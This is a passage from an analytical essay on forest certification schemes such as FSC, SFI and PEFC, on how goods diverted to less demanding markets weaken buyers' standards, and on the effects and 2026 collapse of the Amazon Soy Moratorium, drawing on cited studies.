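Bernstein and Cashore argue that a scheme cannot gain that much authority through calculated self-interest alone, and that people must also change their views through debate. Most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying plantations or old-growth forests. After long discussions, some activists accepted that fast-growing plantations could reduce demand for wood from elsewhere, and FSC began allowing responsible logging in old-growth forests. Meanwhile, many firms in Europe and North America began to describe certification as a normal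 part of business.

Bernstein and Cashore acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this was conviction. A company that wants to sell to B&Q has good reason to say it believes in certification. They also point to a circularity in their account. People are most willing to argue in good faith, without threats, inside institutions they already accept, but a scheme needs that kind of argument to become accepted.

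### The rise of rival schemes

Most large forest companies in North America and Europe initially rejected FSC and said that existing laws were enough. When that did not satisfy their customers, the companies' trade associations set up their own schemes.

The American Forest & Paper Association, whose members owned tens of millions of acres, started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1995. *Timber Industry Goes to Battle Over Rival Seals for 'Green' Wood* (Kim and Carlton, 2001) reports that members had to enrol but were trusted to comply. In 1999 the association added optional certification by an outside auditor. SFI allowed clear-cuts averaging 120 acres and set no limit on herbicides, while FSC discouraged clear-cuts above 40 acres and wanted companies to use as little herbicide as possible. The association replied that its members' clear-cuts averaged only 60 acres and that members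 generally applied herbicides once or twice in the life of a tree.

Critics pointed to Pacific Lumber, a Californian company that stayed in the programme although it had, by its own account, broken state forestry rules about 300 times between 1996 and 1999. The association answered that Pacific Lumber was enrolled but not certified, and that the programme required only continuous improvement. State officials confirmed that the violations had fallen sharply. Shoppers and busy retailers could easily miss the difference between enrolled and certified, and the association was planning a $25 million advertising campaign for its label.

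In Europe, forest owners created PEFC in 1999. They had developed many of its national schemes to compete with FSC or pre-empt it. By 2001, according to Bass and colleagues, PEFC covered 35 million hectares and FSC, six years older, covered 22 million. The owners wanted to avoid strict rules, but Bass and colleagues found that schemes also multiplied because different producers and markets needed different things, and that disputes were often about who dominated a scheme and who was left out.

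These rivals made FSC's difficulty worse, because a company could now satisfy some customers without meeting FSC's standard. But retailers wanted protection from campaigners, and a label that the industry awarded to itself offered very little. The American association first gave SFI an external advisory committee. When that did not convince the market, the association handed control of the rules to a board that included academics and environmentalists. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, observe that competition changed both schemes. SFI turned many of its flexible rules into systematic ones, while FSC made some of its principles easier for industry to accept.

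### What retailers and FSC did when certified wood was scarce

Retailers had promised to sell certified wood before there was enough of it, so they too had an interest in easier rules. In 2001 Home Depot was stocking more FSC wood than two years earlier, but FSC was certifying far too little to fill the company's shelves, and Home Depot was studying how SFI compared with FSC.

B&Q's policy shows how a buyer can relax a commitment by changing which certificates count. According to B&Q's slides, the company announced in 1995 that all its timber must be FSC-certified by 1999. In the slide for 1999, B&Q described virtually all its timber as "independently certified", a looser description. After revising its policy in 2000, B&Q accepted FSC and four national schemes, from Finland, Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain, that it described as working with FSC. This helped B&Q considerably, because a fifth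 of its relevant stock in 2001 had only the Finnish certificate.

TTJ later reported that B&Q would phase out Finnish-certified timber over three to five years and move towards an FSC-only policy. Greenpeace had harshly criticised the Finnish scheme in a report the same week, though B&Q said it had been discussing the change for some time and now believed that FSC could supply the volumes it needed. B&Q reviewed the schemes relevant to its British business and judged FSC the best, but continued to accept timber certified by the Indonesian scheme, Lembaga Ekolabel Indonesia. Today it accepts PEFC certificates, which Finnish forest owners can get. B&Q's recognition of a scheme seems to have depended on how much wood the scheme could supply and how much criticism it attracted, both of which changed.

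FSC responded to the same shortage in 2000 by cutting the certified share required for labelled paper and fibreboard from 70 to 30 percent. According to BuildingGreen's *New FSC Content Policy for Certified Wood Products* (2000), the 30 percent minimum applied only to virgin fibre. If recycled fibre made up the rest of the product, certified fibre could be as little as 17.5 percent of the total. The threshold for solid timber was 70 percent.

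Certified forest managers had to follow the same rules as before the change, but the label on a sheet of fibreboard now guaranteed much less. This got around the difficulty of the second phase by bringing in paper and board makers without giving campaigners a weaker forestry standard to attack. It also created a new risk, since up to 70 percent of the virgin fibre in a labelled product could come from uncertified forests, including bad ones. In 2002 FSC added controls on the uncertified part to keep out wood from controversial sources.

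FSC later tightened the rule. It raised the minimum share of certified material in mixed products. After consultations between 2005 and 2007, it also rewrote its chain-of-custody standard, and described the new version as stricter because it phased out the special provisions for chip and fibre products. The concession therefore seems to have been a response to scarcity rather than the start of a steady decline in its standards.

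### Which way the rules have moved since

Researchers disagreed for years about whether competition between schemes was raising or lowering standards. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the disagreement to their measuring different things. A scheme can widen its scope by covering more issues, become more prescriptive by replacing advice with firm requirements, or raise its performance level by demanding more on a given issue, such as a wider strip of unlogged land beside a stream.

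A comparison of the American FSC standard with SFI on 48 social and environmental issues found that the two schemes covered similar issues and that neither changed its scope much between 2008 and 2016. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC changed more, which widened the gap between them. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's might even benefit them.

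Two schemes can cover the same issue but set different requirements, as SFI and FSC did for indigenous peoples. SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights, while FSC required their free, prior and informed consent, on private as well as public land.

On this evidence, competition did not cause a race to the bottom in the United States. The schemes also did not converge, although one would expect them to if they were approaching the third phase. SFI may even have made it easier for FSC to stay strict. Companies that found FSC too expensive could choose SFI instead, so FSC was under less pressure to accommodate them, though it also remained smaller than it might have been.

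The comparison covers only written rules, not how strictly auditors applied them. Of PEFC's many national schemes, it includes only SFI, which PEFC endorsed in 2005. The rules of a Finnish or Brazilian scheme endorsed by PEFC may have changed differently.

### Why support differed from place to place

Companies' support for FSC differed from place to place, so it depended on more than how strict the rules were. In *Governing through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Deanna Newsom compared five places and explained the differences by how much producers depended on foreign customers, how the forest sector was organised, and how much conflict there had already been over forestry.

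| Place | Conditions | What producers supported |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Large companies that exported most of their wood and had faced years of protest | Several large companies turned towards FSC, with conditions |
| United States | A large home market and a strong national industry association | Mostly SFI |
| Britain | Heavy dependence on imports, and retailers who asked for FSC | A national standard that FSC recognised |
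| Germany | Many small owners with strong associations | Mostly PEFC, with FSC in some public forests |
| Sweden | Large exporting companies, and small owners with their own associations | FSC among the large companies, PEFC among the small owners |

Sweden is the most useful case because its large companies and small owners worked under the same government and forestry law. The large companies sold directly to British and German customers who asked for FSC. The small owners were further from those customers, and their associations offered them an alternative. But with five cases and at least three explanations, it is difficult to say how much each explanation mattered.

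Lawson and Cashore got closer to a controlled comparison by following one company, JD Irving, in two regions with similar forests, the Maritime provinces of Canada and the north-eastern United States. Irving was a family-owned Canadian firm that managed over 2 million hectares. It supported FSC early in both regions because Home Depot was a customer, critics had attacked its logging, and it wanted to stand out from competitors who preferred industry schemes. It announced a certificate for its Black Brook forest in New Brunswick in October 1998 and another for its Allagash forest in Maine in June 2000.

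Each region then had to write its own detailed FSC standard. In the American process, the decision rules were clear from the start and the discussions were fairly friendly. Environmental groups there had already worked with forest companies on other problems, and the land manager Seven Islands, certified since 1993, had a moderating influence. In the Maritimes, campaigners had spent decades opposing pesticide spraying against the spruce budworm, and felt that government and industry had shut them out. FSC gave them votes they had never had in public policy, and some used them to restrain Irving. The company came to feel excluded and withdrew its support for FSC in the Maritimes, but continued to support it in the United States.

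Irving had the same customers and owners in both places, so neither can explain why it left only one process. The case suggests that local disputes carry over into a certification scheme. It also complicates the idea that giving every group a vote makes a scheme more legitimate, because Irving left the process that gave long-excluded critics a say.

### How much of the market was built by governments and foundations

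The sociologist Tim Bartley raised a more basic objection to the whole account. In *Certifying Forests and Factories* (2003) and later work, he argued that governments and charitable foundations, not just demand from buyers, did much to create certification. Austria passed a law in 1992 requiring labels on tropical timber, but dropped the requirement after Malaysia and Indonesia objected that it violated international trade rules. The Austrian government then helped fund FSC, which could set similar requirements without breaking those rules because it was private. American foundations paid for much of the early work on certification and for organisations that promoted it.

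Governments and aid agencies were the largest source of money for WWF's network of buyer groups. Bass and colleagues studied certified community forests in Bolivia, Honduras, Mexico, Papua New Guinea and Zambia, and found that outsiders had invariably driven certification and donors had often subsidised it heavily. They doubted that the communities would continue with certification once the support ended, unless they had secure markets. Citing Bartley, Dingwerth (2017) writes in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* that new schemes could raise money more easily if they copied FSC. Donors therefore also influenced the design of later schemes.

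The grants don't contradict Cashore's definition, since a grant does not compel anyone to comply. But they make it less likely that buyers' demand alone was enough to launch a scheme. B&Q's orders gave Polish and South African producers a reason to get certified, while public and charitable money helped pay for the standard and for the groups that organised the demand.

### Other ways a scheme can end up

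Bernstein and Cashore said that progress to the third phase was far from inevitable, although the word "phases" suggests that a scheme will move through them in order unless something goes wrong. They had no example of a scheme that had fully reached the third phase, and they derived the conditions for reaching it from other theories. Their account therefore partly describes what supporters of certification hope for. It is also hard to disprove, because a scheme that gains support, loses it and gains it again can count as being in the second phase forever.

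Levin and colleagues, including Cashore himself, wrote in 2009 that the three phases cover only the scenario in which a scheme aims for full political legitimacy. They listed four other possible outcomes from earlier research and added one of their own, which they called symbiosis.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Niche | The scheme stays strict and governs a small part of the market |
| Weak scheme | The scheme becomes established but has little force |
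| Hybrid | Private and government authority combine |
| Government takeover | The state regulates the problem itself |
| Symbiosis | Certification deals with problems that an existing public agreement leaves open |

Their example of symbiosis comes from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. These projects were also supposed to help the host country develop, but critics found that few did, and some could damage wildlife. Reopening the treaty to fix this would have been slow and risky, so environmental groups backed the Gold Standard, a certificate for projects that met additional social and environmental criteria. Its founders did not have to persuade a whole industry to accept a new authority, because the treaty had already created the projects and the buyers.

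Forest certification now combines some features of private and public regulation. Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, found that the schemes were officially voluntary but increasingly mandatory in practice, and that they were gradually linking up with government programmes. FSC and PEFC have since revised their standards in response to laws against importing illegal timber, and some governments ask for certification when they buy wood.

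Grabs, Auld and Cashore write in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars with the same evidence have given very different answers about which problems private governance can solve.

### The phase FSC has reached

In 2007 Bernstein and Cashore placed forestry in the second phase, and it still belongs there. The idea of certification has gained more acceptance than any particular scheme. Dingwerth argues that the first private rule-makers of the 1990s had to justify their existence, whereas later ones could largely take acceptance of private rules for granted. After 2004, leading schemes including FSC used a shared code of good practice mainly to distinguish themselves from competitors they considered less credible. A large retailer today would find it odd to have no policy on certified wood, but it can still choose which certificates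 to ask for. Certification in general is therefore close to cognitive acceptance, while individual schemes are not.

Support for FSC remains largely pragmatic. B&Q also accepts FSC's main rival, Home Depot's general preference doesn't specify a scheme, and six regional directorates of Poland's state forests gave up their FSC certificates. If FSC had reached the third phase, the directorates would have stayed and fought over the rules from within the scheme.

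## Diversion of uncertified goods to less demanding markets

Diversion is the sale of uncertified goods to buyers who do not ask for certificates. A forest owner who leaves FSC, or never joins it, can still sell wood to these buyers. Diversion is the main reason a supplier that refuses a retailer's terms may lose very little. It also means a retailer can fully meet its target while loggers do as much damage as before for other customers.

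Diversion can happen in three ways. In reshuffling, strict buyers take the goods of producers who already met the standard and other buyers take the rest, so no producer changes its practices. In displacement, the buyers' rule stops the harm in one place, but production moves to new land elsewhere. Strict buyers may also leave a risky region altogether, so that its producers sell only to customers who don't require the standard.

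### The arithmetic of reshuffling

Suppose that 100 forests each produce one unit of timber and that 30 of them already meet the standard. If retailers demand 25 certified units, auditors can certify 25 of those 30 forests, and the retailers can buy their timber while other customers buy the remaining 75 units. The retailers would then sell only certified timber, even though no forester had changed how they manage their forest.

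If the retailers demand 50 units, the 30 good forests are not enough, and up to 20 others have to change. In general, if D is the certified demand and S is the supply that already complied, the most that can change is

max(0, D − S)

| Certified demand (of 100 units) | Most that can change if 30 already comply | Most that can change if 10 already comply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 15 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 |
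| 80 | 50 | 70 |

A stricter standard, which fewer forests meet at the start, therefore gets more change out of the same demand, provided that the demand survives the higher cost. The result may also fall short of the maximum, because retailers who can't find enough certified wood may miss their targets instead of paying for more. (The same sum would apply to AI if demanding customers bought from developers who already met a standard while everyone else used uncertified models.)

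The formula assumes that strict buyers go first to producers who already comply. This is plausible, since those producers can get certified most cheaply, but it doesn't always happen. Bass and colleagues found that most companies first asked their existing suppliers to get certified and looked elsewhere only if those suppliers showed no interest. If all 25 units of demand went to suppliers who did not comply, and the buyers stayed with them, 25 forests would change instead of none.

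Homebase switched from Finnish to certified Swedish wood, and the Finnish mills could presumably sell theirs to other buyers. Threatening to switch can lead a supplier to manage its forests better, but switching may only move the order to forests that already met the standard.

D also has to include certified wood that no final buyer asked for, such as the extra boards the door factory in the earlier example bought to avoid keeping separate stocks.

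### Timber outside the strict markets

For most of the world's wood, D was tiny. Bass and colleagues put the 1996 harvest at 3,358 million cubic metres and estimated that only 6 to 8 percent entered international trade, mostly between countries in the same region. The harvest includes firewood and charcoal, so the traded share of timber for building and furniture must have been higher. Some strict buyers, such as Home Depot, also bought domestic wood, but a forest owner in the tropics was unlikely to have a customer like B&Q.

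Asia accounted for more than 80 percent of tropical wood exports and more than 70 percent of imports by value, but demand for certified timber had yet to develop there in 2001. Murphy and Bendell warned in 1999 that schemes like FSC relied on the sensitivities of Northern markets and might not work where consumers put less pressure on companies.

One answer was to create demand in the producing countries. In April 2000 Friends of the Earth helped start a buyer group in Brazil, with 42 members ranging from small furniture designers to a construction company that used over 120,000 cubic metres of wood a year. The group aimed to buy 20 percent of its wood from certified sources by 2002 and 50 percent by 2005. But some members were exporters who joined to satisfy their American and European customers.

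Standards can also matter less when an industry that used to sell to strict buyers finds less demanding customers. In *What Happens When the Market Shifts to China?*, Kaplinsky, Terheggen and Tijaja (2010) studied timber from Gabon and cassava from Thailand as Chinese demand for commodities grew and demand from rich northern economies declined. They expected standards of all kinds to become less important in these supply chains, and producers to find it harder to move into more valuable products. A later version, *China as a Final Market*, reports that both case studies confirmed this.

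Two industries are a small sample, and a declining role for standards does not by itself prove that foresters logged more carelessly. But we would expect this finding from the supplier's inequality when fewer of a producer's customers ask for a certificate.

### When strict buyers leave

B&Q's departure from Brazil in the early 1990s was an exit of this kind. Over the following years, B&Q also reduced its trade in tropical timber or replaced the timber with certified plantation eucalyptus and pine. Bass and colleagues saw a risk that other responsible buyers would also prefer "safe" softwood and plantations, and so have no influence on the forests that the protests had been about.

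Cutting purchases from a country appeals to retailers because it improves their own record at once, whatever happens in the forest, and needs no cooperation from loggers. Home Depot's cut in its Indonesian purchases, for instance, does not show whether Indonesian loggers felled less or sold to other buyers.

An exit can still help if enough buyers leave together, or if they make clear what would bring them back.

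### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Soy provides better evidence about diversion than timber does, because satellites record when and where forest is cleared. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Amazon. Two months later the associations of Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly deforested land there. The members handled about 90 percent of the soy grown in the region. They agreed to the ban, known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, for two years at first, renewed it repeatedly, and extended it indefinitely in 2016.

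The Moratorium set a condition for market access without using a certificate. A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies compared maps of soy fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. Each year it listed the farms that had planted soy on land cleared after the cut-off date (originally July 2006, later July 2008). Traders had to check the list before buying.

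Deforestation fell steeply after 2006, but the government was also cracking down on it. To separate the Moratorium's effect from the government's, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) combined three comparisons: the years before and after the Moratorium began; the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the Moratorium did not apply; and land suitable for soy and land that was not.

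In the Amazon, yearly deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. The Moratorium cannot explain the whole difference, because the same comparison gave 0.42 points in the Cerrado, where it did not apply. The researchers used both comparisons, controlled for other differences between places, and estimated that the Moratorium reduced yearly deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by 0.66 ± 0.32 points. That is about 35 percent less deforestation than there would have been without it. Over ten years, it saved an estimated 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of forest.

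This accounts for only about a quarter of the total decline on that land. The effect also depended on public institutions. The study found the largest reduction where the working group monitored soy and farmers had entered their land in the government's property register, and no significant reduction where neither was in place.

Farmers could comply fairly easily because the Amazon already had plenty of cleared land. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, estimate that 9.7 to 15 million hectares deforested before the cut-off date were available. The region's soy area more than tripled under the Moratorium, with little direct clearing of forest.

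### How much deforestation moved elsewhere

Soy farmers who could not clear forest in the Amazon might have cleared the Cerrado instead, or bought old pasture from ranchers who then cleared new forest for their cattle. Researchers call this leakage and measure it as the extra deforestation outside the area a rule covers, divided by the deforestation the rule prevents inside it.

Heilmayr and colleagues looked for leakage in several places. After the Moratorium began, forest loss on soy-suitable Cerrado land near the Amazon boundary did not rise relative to land further away. Deforestation in parts of the Amazon that the working group did not monitor did not rise relative to the Cerrado, and soy farmers did not seem to be clearing more of their own land for other uses. But these tests can only detect a rise in one place relative to another, and the researchers said they could not rule out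 leakage further away.

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) tries to estimate those more distant effects with a model of the world economy. In the model, a ban on clearing forest makes farmland scarcer, which raises land rents and crop prices. Landowners who are free to clear forest then have more reason to do so. The researchers ran the model for 2011 to 2016, with and without the ban.

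| Effect of the Moratorium in the model, 2011–2016 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Deforestation prevented where the ban applied | 409,000 |
| Net saving in Brazil after domestic leakage of 53 percent | 194,000 |
| Net saving worldwide | 180,000 |

For every 100 hectares saved, Brazilians cleared about 53 elsewhere in the country, and landowners abroad cleared about 3. Leakage across borders was small because Brazil's main competitor in the Chinese soy market is the United States, where farmers could grow more soy on existing farmland. Villoria and colleagues point out that palm oil is different because oil palms mostly grow in climates that also support rainforest, so a ban in one country is much more likely to cause deforestation in another.

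The two studies disagree about leakage within the Amazon. Villoria's model places much of it in areas that the Moratorium did not effectively cover, while Heilmayr and colleagues found no relative increase in clearing in areas without monitoring. The model assumes that scarcer land leads to clearing elsewhere, so it would always find some leakage, and the amount depends on how strongly landowners respond to prices. The satellite comparison would miss any increase that affected the Amazon and the Cerrado alike. The true figure may well lie between the two estimates, but even 53 percent leakage would leave almost half of the benefit.

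### Cattle and palm oil

Large meatpackers in the Brazilian Amazon made similar promises about three years after the soy traders, with much poorer results. *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) studied Mato Grosso and Pará. Slaughterhouses there came under the agreements at different times between 2007 and 2015, some because a signatory bought them, which made it possible to compare the forests around them. By the end of 2014, the agreements had had no average effect on forest cover near participating slaughterhouses.

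Cattle are easier to divert than soy because they may be born on one ranch and fattened on another before slaughter, and the meatpackers checked only the last ranch. According to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, ranches that sold directly to the meatpackers reduced deforestation. But ranchers with illegal or recent clearing commonly passed their animals through a compliant ranch first, and overall deforestation hardly changed.

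The agreements may even have done harm in some places. Moffette and Gibbs found that the agreements pushed cattle into areas where soy had previously expanded, which increased competition for land and led to more deforestation. Each rule covered only one product, but the two interacted badly because soy farmers and ranchers wanted the same land.

Soy had the same problem with indirect suppliers, on a smaller scale. Only 45 percent of traders wrote the Moratorium's terms into their contracts for soy they bought indirectly. In 2018 farmers grew soy on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after the cut-off date.

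*Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (2026) reports that companies mostly kept their commitments, but that the commitments did not reduce deforestation below what it would have been without them. The commitments typically covered all of a company's operations, in Indonesia and abroad, so they probably caused little leakage. Reshuffling would produce both results if most of the companies that made commitments had little forest left to clear. Pressure on the whole industry, including companies that had made no commitments, could also produce them.

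The same study found that certification by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, the industry's main certification scheme, did more to reduce deforestation on plantations. Some of that deforestation may have shifted to other areas, however.

### What makes diversion difficult

The soy traders' large share of the market was probably their greatest advantage over other strict buyers. Suppose farmers in a district grow 100 tonnes of soy, including 20 tonnes on recently cleared land. If traders without a commitment buy 40 tonnes, farmers can sell them all the soy from cleared land and lose nothing. If those traders buy only 10 tonnes, the other 10 tonnes from cleared land have no buyer. Farmers then compete to sell to those traders, the price of soy from cleared land falls, and clearing forest becomes a worse investment.

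The reshuffling formula implies that a small increase in the strict buyers' share can have no effect from one starting share and a large effect from another.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the soy committed companies must buy for a ban to work, so Villoria and colleagues tried several thresholds. Under their strictest assumption, a ban worked only in municipalities where these companies bought at least 75 percent of the exported soy. Only 10 percent of Brazil's forests lay in municipalities where the Moratorium's members had that share, which is why the leakage in their model was so high. Heilmayr and colleagues report that individual companies' promises covered less than half of soy exports in the Cerrado.

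A commitment that covers a whole company has a much wider effect than one that covers only the goods it sells to a strict customer. The European Union bought 9 percent of Brazil's soy exports in 2017. But the companies that sold to the EU, counting everything they exported, had a combined market share of at least 75 percent in places with 52 percent of Brazil's soy area. If all of them had refused soy from newly cleared land for any customer, the model predicts a net saving of 419,000 hectares in Brazil, more than twice the Moratorium's. Requiring the same of every company that sold to China would have saved only slightly more, because most companies sold to both.

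These results depend on the companies not separating their soy. Villoria and colleagues think separation would be too expensive, for much the same reason that some South African factories bought only certified wood. But they acknowledge that traders might separate their soy anyway, or give up their European customers, if the EU's rules cost more than the sales were worth. That was becoming more plausible because the EU's share of Brazilian exports had halved since 2011.

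A farmer can also divert part of a single farm's crop, selling soy from old fields to strict traders and soy from new fields to others. To prevent this, Rausch and colleagues want any successor to the Moratorium to judge whole properties.

If other large markets adopted similar rules, companies would have fewer places to divert goods. China bought 82 percent of Brazil's soy exports in 2017, so if companies separated their supplies, a Chinese requirement would matter far more than a European one. So far China has only signalled an interest in sustainability standards for imports, and Rausch and colleagues say the EU's deforestation law has been weakened and delayed.

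### The end of the Moratorium

Brazilian law allows landowners in the Amazon to clear 20 percent of their land, but the traders refused soy from any recently cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Soy farmers had objected to this for years. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that set stricter environmental conditions than the law required. The Supreme Federal Court (STF) first suspended it, then allowed the main provision to take effect from 1 January 2026. The court reasoned that a state does not have to give new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law does, according to the summary in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025).

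The traders were also facing a cartel investigation. *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) reports that Brazil's competition authority, CADE, called the pact "anticompetitive" in 2025. The features that made diversion hard also made the pact vulnerable to this charge, because companies that bought 90 percent of a crop had agreed on whom to refuse, as a cartel might. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received under the Moratorium and in nearby areas outside it, which is evidence against price-fixing. But a farmer on the list could still complain that nearly every buyer had turned him away at once. The court suspended all proceedings about the pact in November 2025 (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025), so CADE's case was on hold when the tax law took effect.

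In January 2026 Abiove, the association of soy processors that had helped found the Moratorium, withdrew from it. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) lists Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Louis Dreyfus and COFCO among Abiove's members, and reports that Amaggi and Glencore, which Abiove did not represent, also left. Abiove said that any company could stay in the pact and give up the tax benefits, but by July the Moratorium's website listed no companies.

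The soy companies faced the same kind of decision as a sawmill considering certification. According to Repórter Brasil (2026), they feared losing state tax incentives worth billions, which they had to weigh against the good opinion of European customers. NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* quotes an estimate that Europe now takes less than 14 percent of Brazil's soy exports. Most of the companies kept their own public promises to reduce deforestation, but they no longer shared a list or a rule. Rausch and colleagues expect such promises to split the market, with clean soy going to strict buyers and the rest to everyone else.

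On 12 August 2026 the court held that the Moratorium was constitutional and, as O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026) reported, ended all the cases against it, including the one at CADE. But it upheld the laws of Mato Grosso and Rondônia that take tax benefits away from companies in such agreements, according to Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon*. Companies may therefore revive the pact, but states may withdraw tax benefits from those that join. Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) reported that Abiove thought a revival unlikely. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the pact as abandoned.

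Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the Moratorium will lead to the loss of 1.4 million hectares of forest over ten years, with a margin of error of 0.67 million. They are not neutral, as WWF helped fund the work and its Brazilian branch took part in the court case. Their forecast also assumes that the Moratorium's effect in its first decade would have continued. The farmers' side relied on a study by a Brazilian competition institute, which concluded that the Moratorium had never reduced deforestation, but specialists interviewed by Repórter Brasil found faults in the study's method.

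There is no sign of the increase yet. Deforestation alerts in the Amazon fell by 36 percent in the year to July 2026, to 2,874 square kilometres, according to AgriBrasilis' *Environmental Report Brazil & Latin America* (2026). However, the traders had been gone for only about half of that year, and landowners who clear forest for soy usually expect to sell the crop several years later. Government enforcement may also be hiding the effect, much as it made the Moratorium's benefits hard to measure.

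## Where certification spread and what it changed on the ground

By the end of 2025, FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares of forest, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and PEFC (2025) counted 296 million. Some forests appear in both totals because their owners hold both certificates. Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024* puts the overlap at about 1.5 percent of the world's forest, or roughly 60 million hectares. Subtracting the overlap leaves a little over 400 million hectares of certified forest, about 10 percent of the world's 4.06 billion.

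Certification must cover a larger share of managed forest than of all forest, since the world total includes forests that nobody logs. *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026) reports that 18 percent of the world's forest lies in protected areas. Excluding those areas would raise the certified share to about 12 percent, and much of the remaining forest isn't managed for timber either. Certified forests also produce more wood than their area suggests. According to a timeline from FSC UK, FSC-certified forests produced 11 percent of the world's wood around 2020, when they made up about 5 percent of its forest.

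The area of certified forest grew quickly and then stopped growing. Eba'a Atyi and Simula (2002), in *Forest certification: pending challenges for tropical timber*, counted 109 million certified hectares in January 2002. By mid-2017 there were 431 million, according to PEFC (2018), counting forests certified by both FSC and PEFC only once. The total is now slightly lower, partly because both schemes suspended their Russian certificates after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

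### Northern certificates and tropical deforestation

Most of this forest is a long way from the places the protesters of 1991 were worried about. Only 13.5 million hectares of FSC's area, or 8 percent, is tropical. PEFC publishes figures by country, which give a similar result:

| Countries | PEFC area, December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, Sweden and Norway, whose forests are mostly boreal | 169 million ha | 57% |
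| Other countries, mostly temperate | 102 million ha | 35% |
| Mainly tropical countries, including all of Brazil | 25 million ha | 8% |

Canada alone has 43 percent of the PEFC-certified forest area. Eba'a Atyi and Simula's report already described tropical countries as lagging behind in 2002, but PEFC added 2.2 million hectares in the Republic of the Congo in 2025, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026).

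Forest loss is distributed very differently from certification. Taylor and colleagues used satellite data to measure the tree canopy lost between 2013 and 2023. Excluding losses from fire, South America lost 44.5 million hectares and North America 26.5 million, although North America had several times as much certified forest. The gap in permanent loss is probably wider, because these figures include logged areas that will grow back.

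Certifying every logging company in the tropics would not have stopped most of the deforestation there, because farming causes most of it. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* attributes at least 90 percent of tropical deforestation between 2011 and 2015 to farm products, notably beef, soy and palm oil. Logging can still contribute by opening roads into remote forests.

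### Who gets certified first

The first producers to get certified tend to be large, already close to meeting the standard, and selling to strict buyers, as they were in Poland and South Africa.

*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) documents the same pattern within Mexico. Certification there began in the mid-1990s, and its promoters first targeted forests that were already well managed, avoiding those with serious illegal logging or deforestation. The certified properties averaged about 19,000 hectares, compared with 3,200 for the others. Almost half of the certified ones were in the northern state of Durango, where owners wanted access to European markets. In the south, government agencies did more to promote certification, because they lacked the staff to enforce forestry law and hoped certification would compensate for the shortage.

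Many forest owners in Mexico did not stay certified. At least 100 forests there had received FSC certificates since 1996, but only 48 had one when Blackman and colleagues wrote.

### Britain

Conditions in Britain strongly favoured certification. Retailers asked for FSC by name, FSC recognised a national standard, and a government department owned a large part of the forest. The area of British woodland with FSC certificates grew from 15,000 hectares in 1998 to over a million in 2001, mostly because the Forestry Commission had all its land certified in 1999. By 2005, 80 percent of the softwood cut in Britain came from FSC-certified forests, according to FSC UK, and the share later reached 87 percent.

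Even so, about half of the country's woodland has no certificate. PEFC lists 1.55 million certified hectares in the United Kingdom, and Forest Research's *Provisional woodlands statistics released* (2026) puts total woodland at 3.30 million hectares. FSC adds little to the certified area because many woods hold both certificates, according to JNCC's *UKBI sustainable forestry*. The likely reason so much is uncertified, given in the British government's *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes*, is that certification costs money and offers little to an owner who isn't mainly interested in selling timber. Buyers' demands therefore reached most of the woods that produced timber for sale and few of the others.

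Certification covers more forest area in Germany, but mostly under the scheme that forest owners there preferred. In 2024 PEFC covered 79.3 percent of German woodland and FSC 10.9 percent, according to the federal environment agency's *Indicator* (Umweltbundesamt, 2025).

### Adoption, practice and forest loss

These figures show how many forest managers have adopted a scheme, but not whether the managers have changed their practices or whether more forest is standing as a result. For example, a manager who starts giving loggers helmets has made a change that auditors are right to require, but it doesn't preserve any more forest.

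The most direct evidence about practice is the list of corrections that auditors give a manager before issuing or renewing a certificate. The studies of these lists that Blackman and colleagues summarise reached different conclusions. Newsom and Hewitt examined 129 certified operations in 21 countries and found that most corrections required real changes on the ground, but the Rainforest Alliance both published their study and ran the certifier involved. In Mexico, an analysis of more than 1,000 corrections at 35 forests found that most were minor and procedural, and that more concerned social, economic and legal issues than the environment. In Bolivia, auditors also asked mainly for small changes, probably because the forests that applied were already among the best.

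The lists can understate or overstate what certification changed, since they leave out anything a manager improved before the auditors arrived and include things he might have done anyway.

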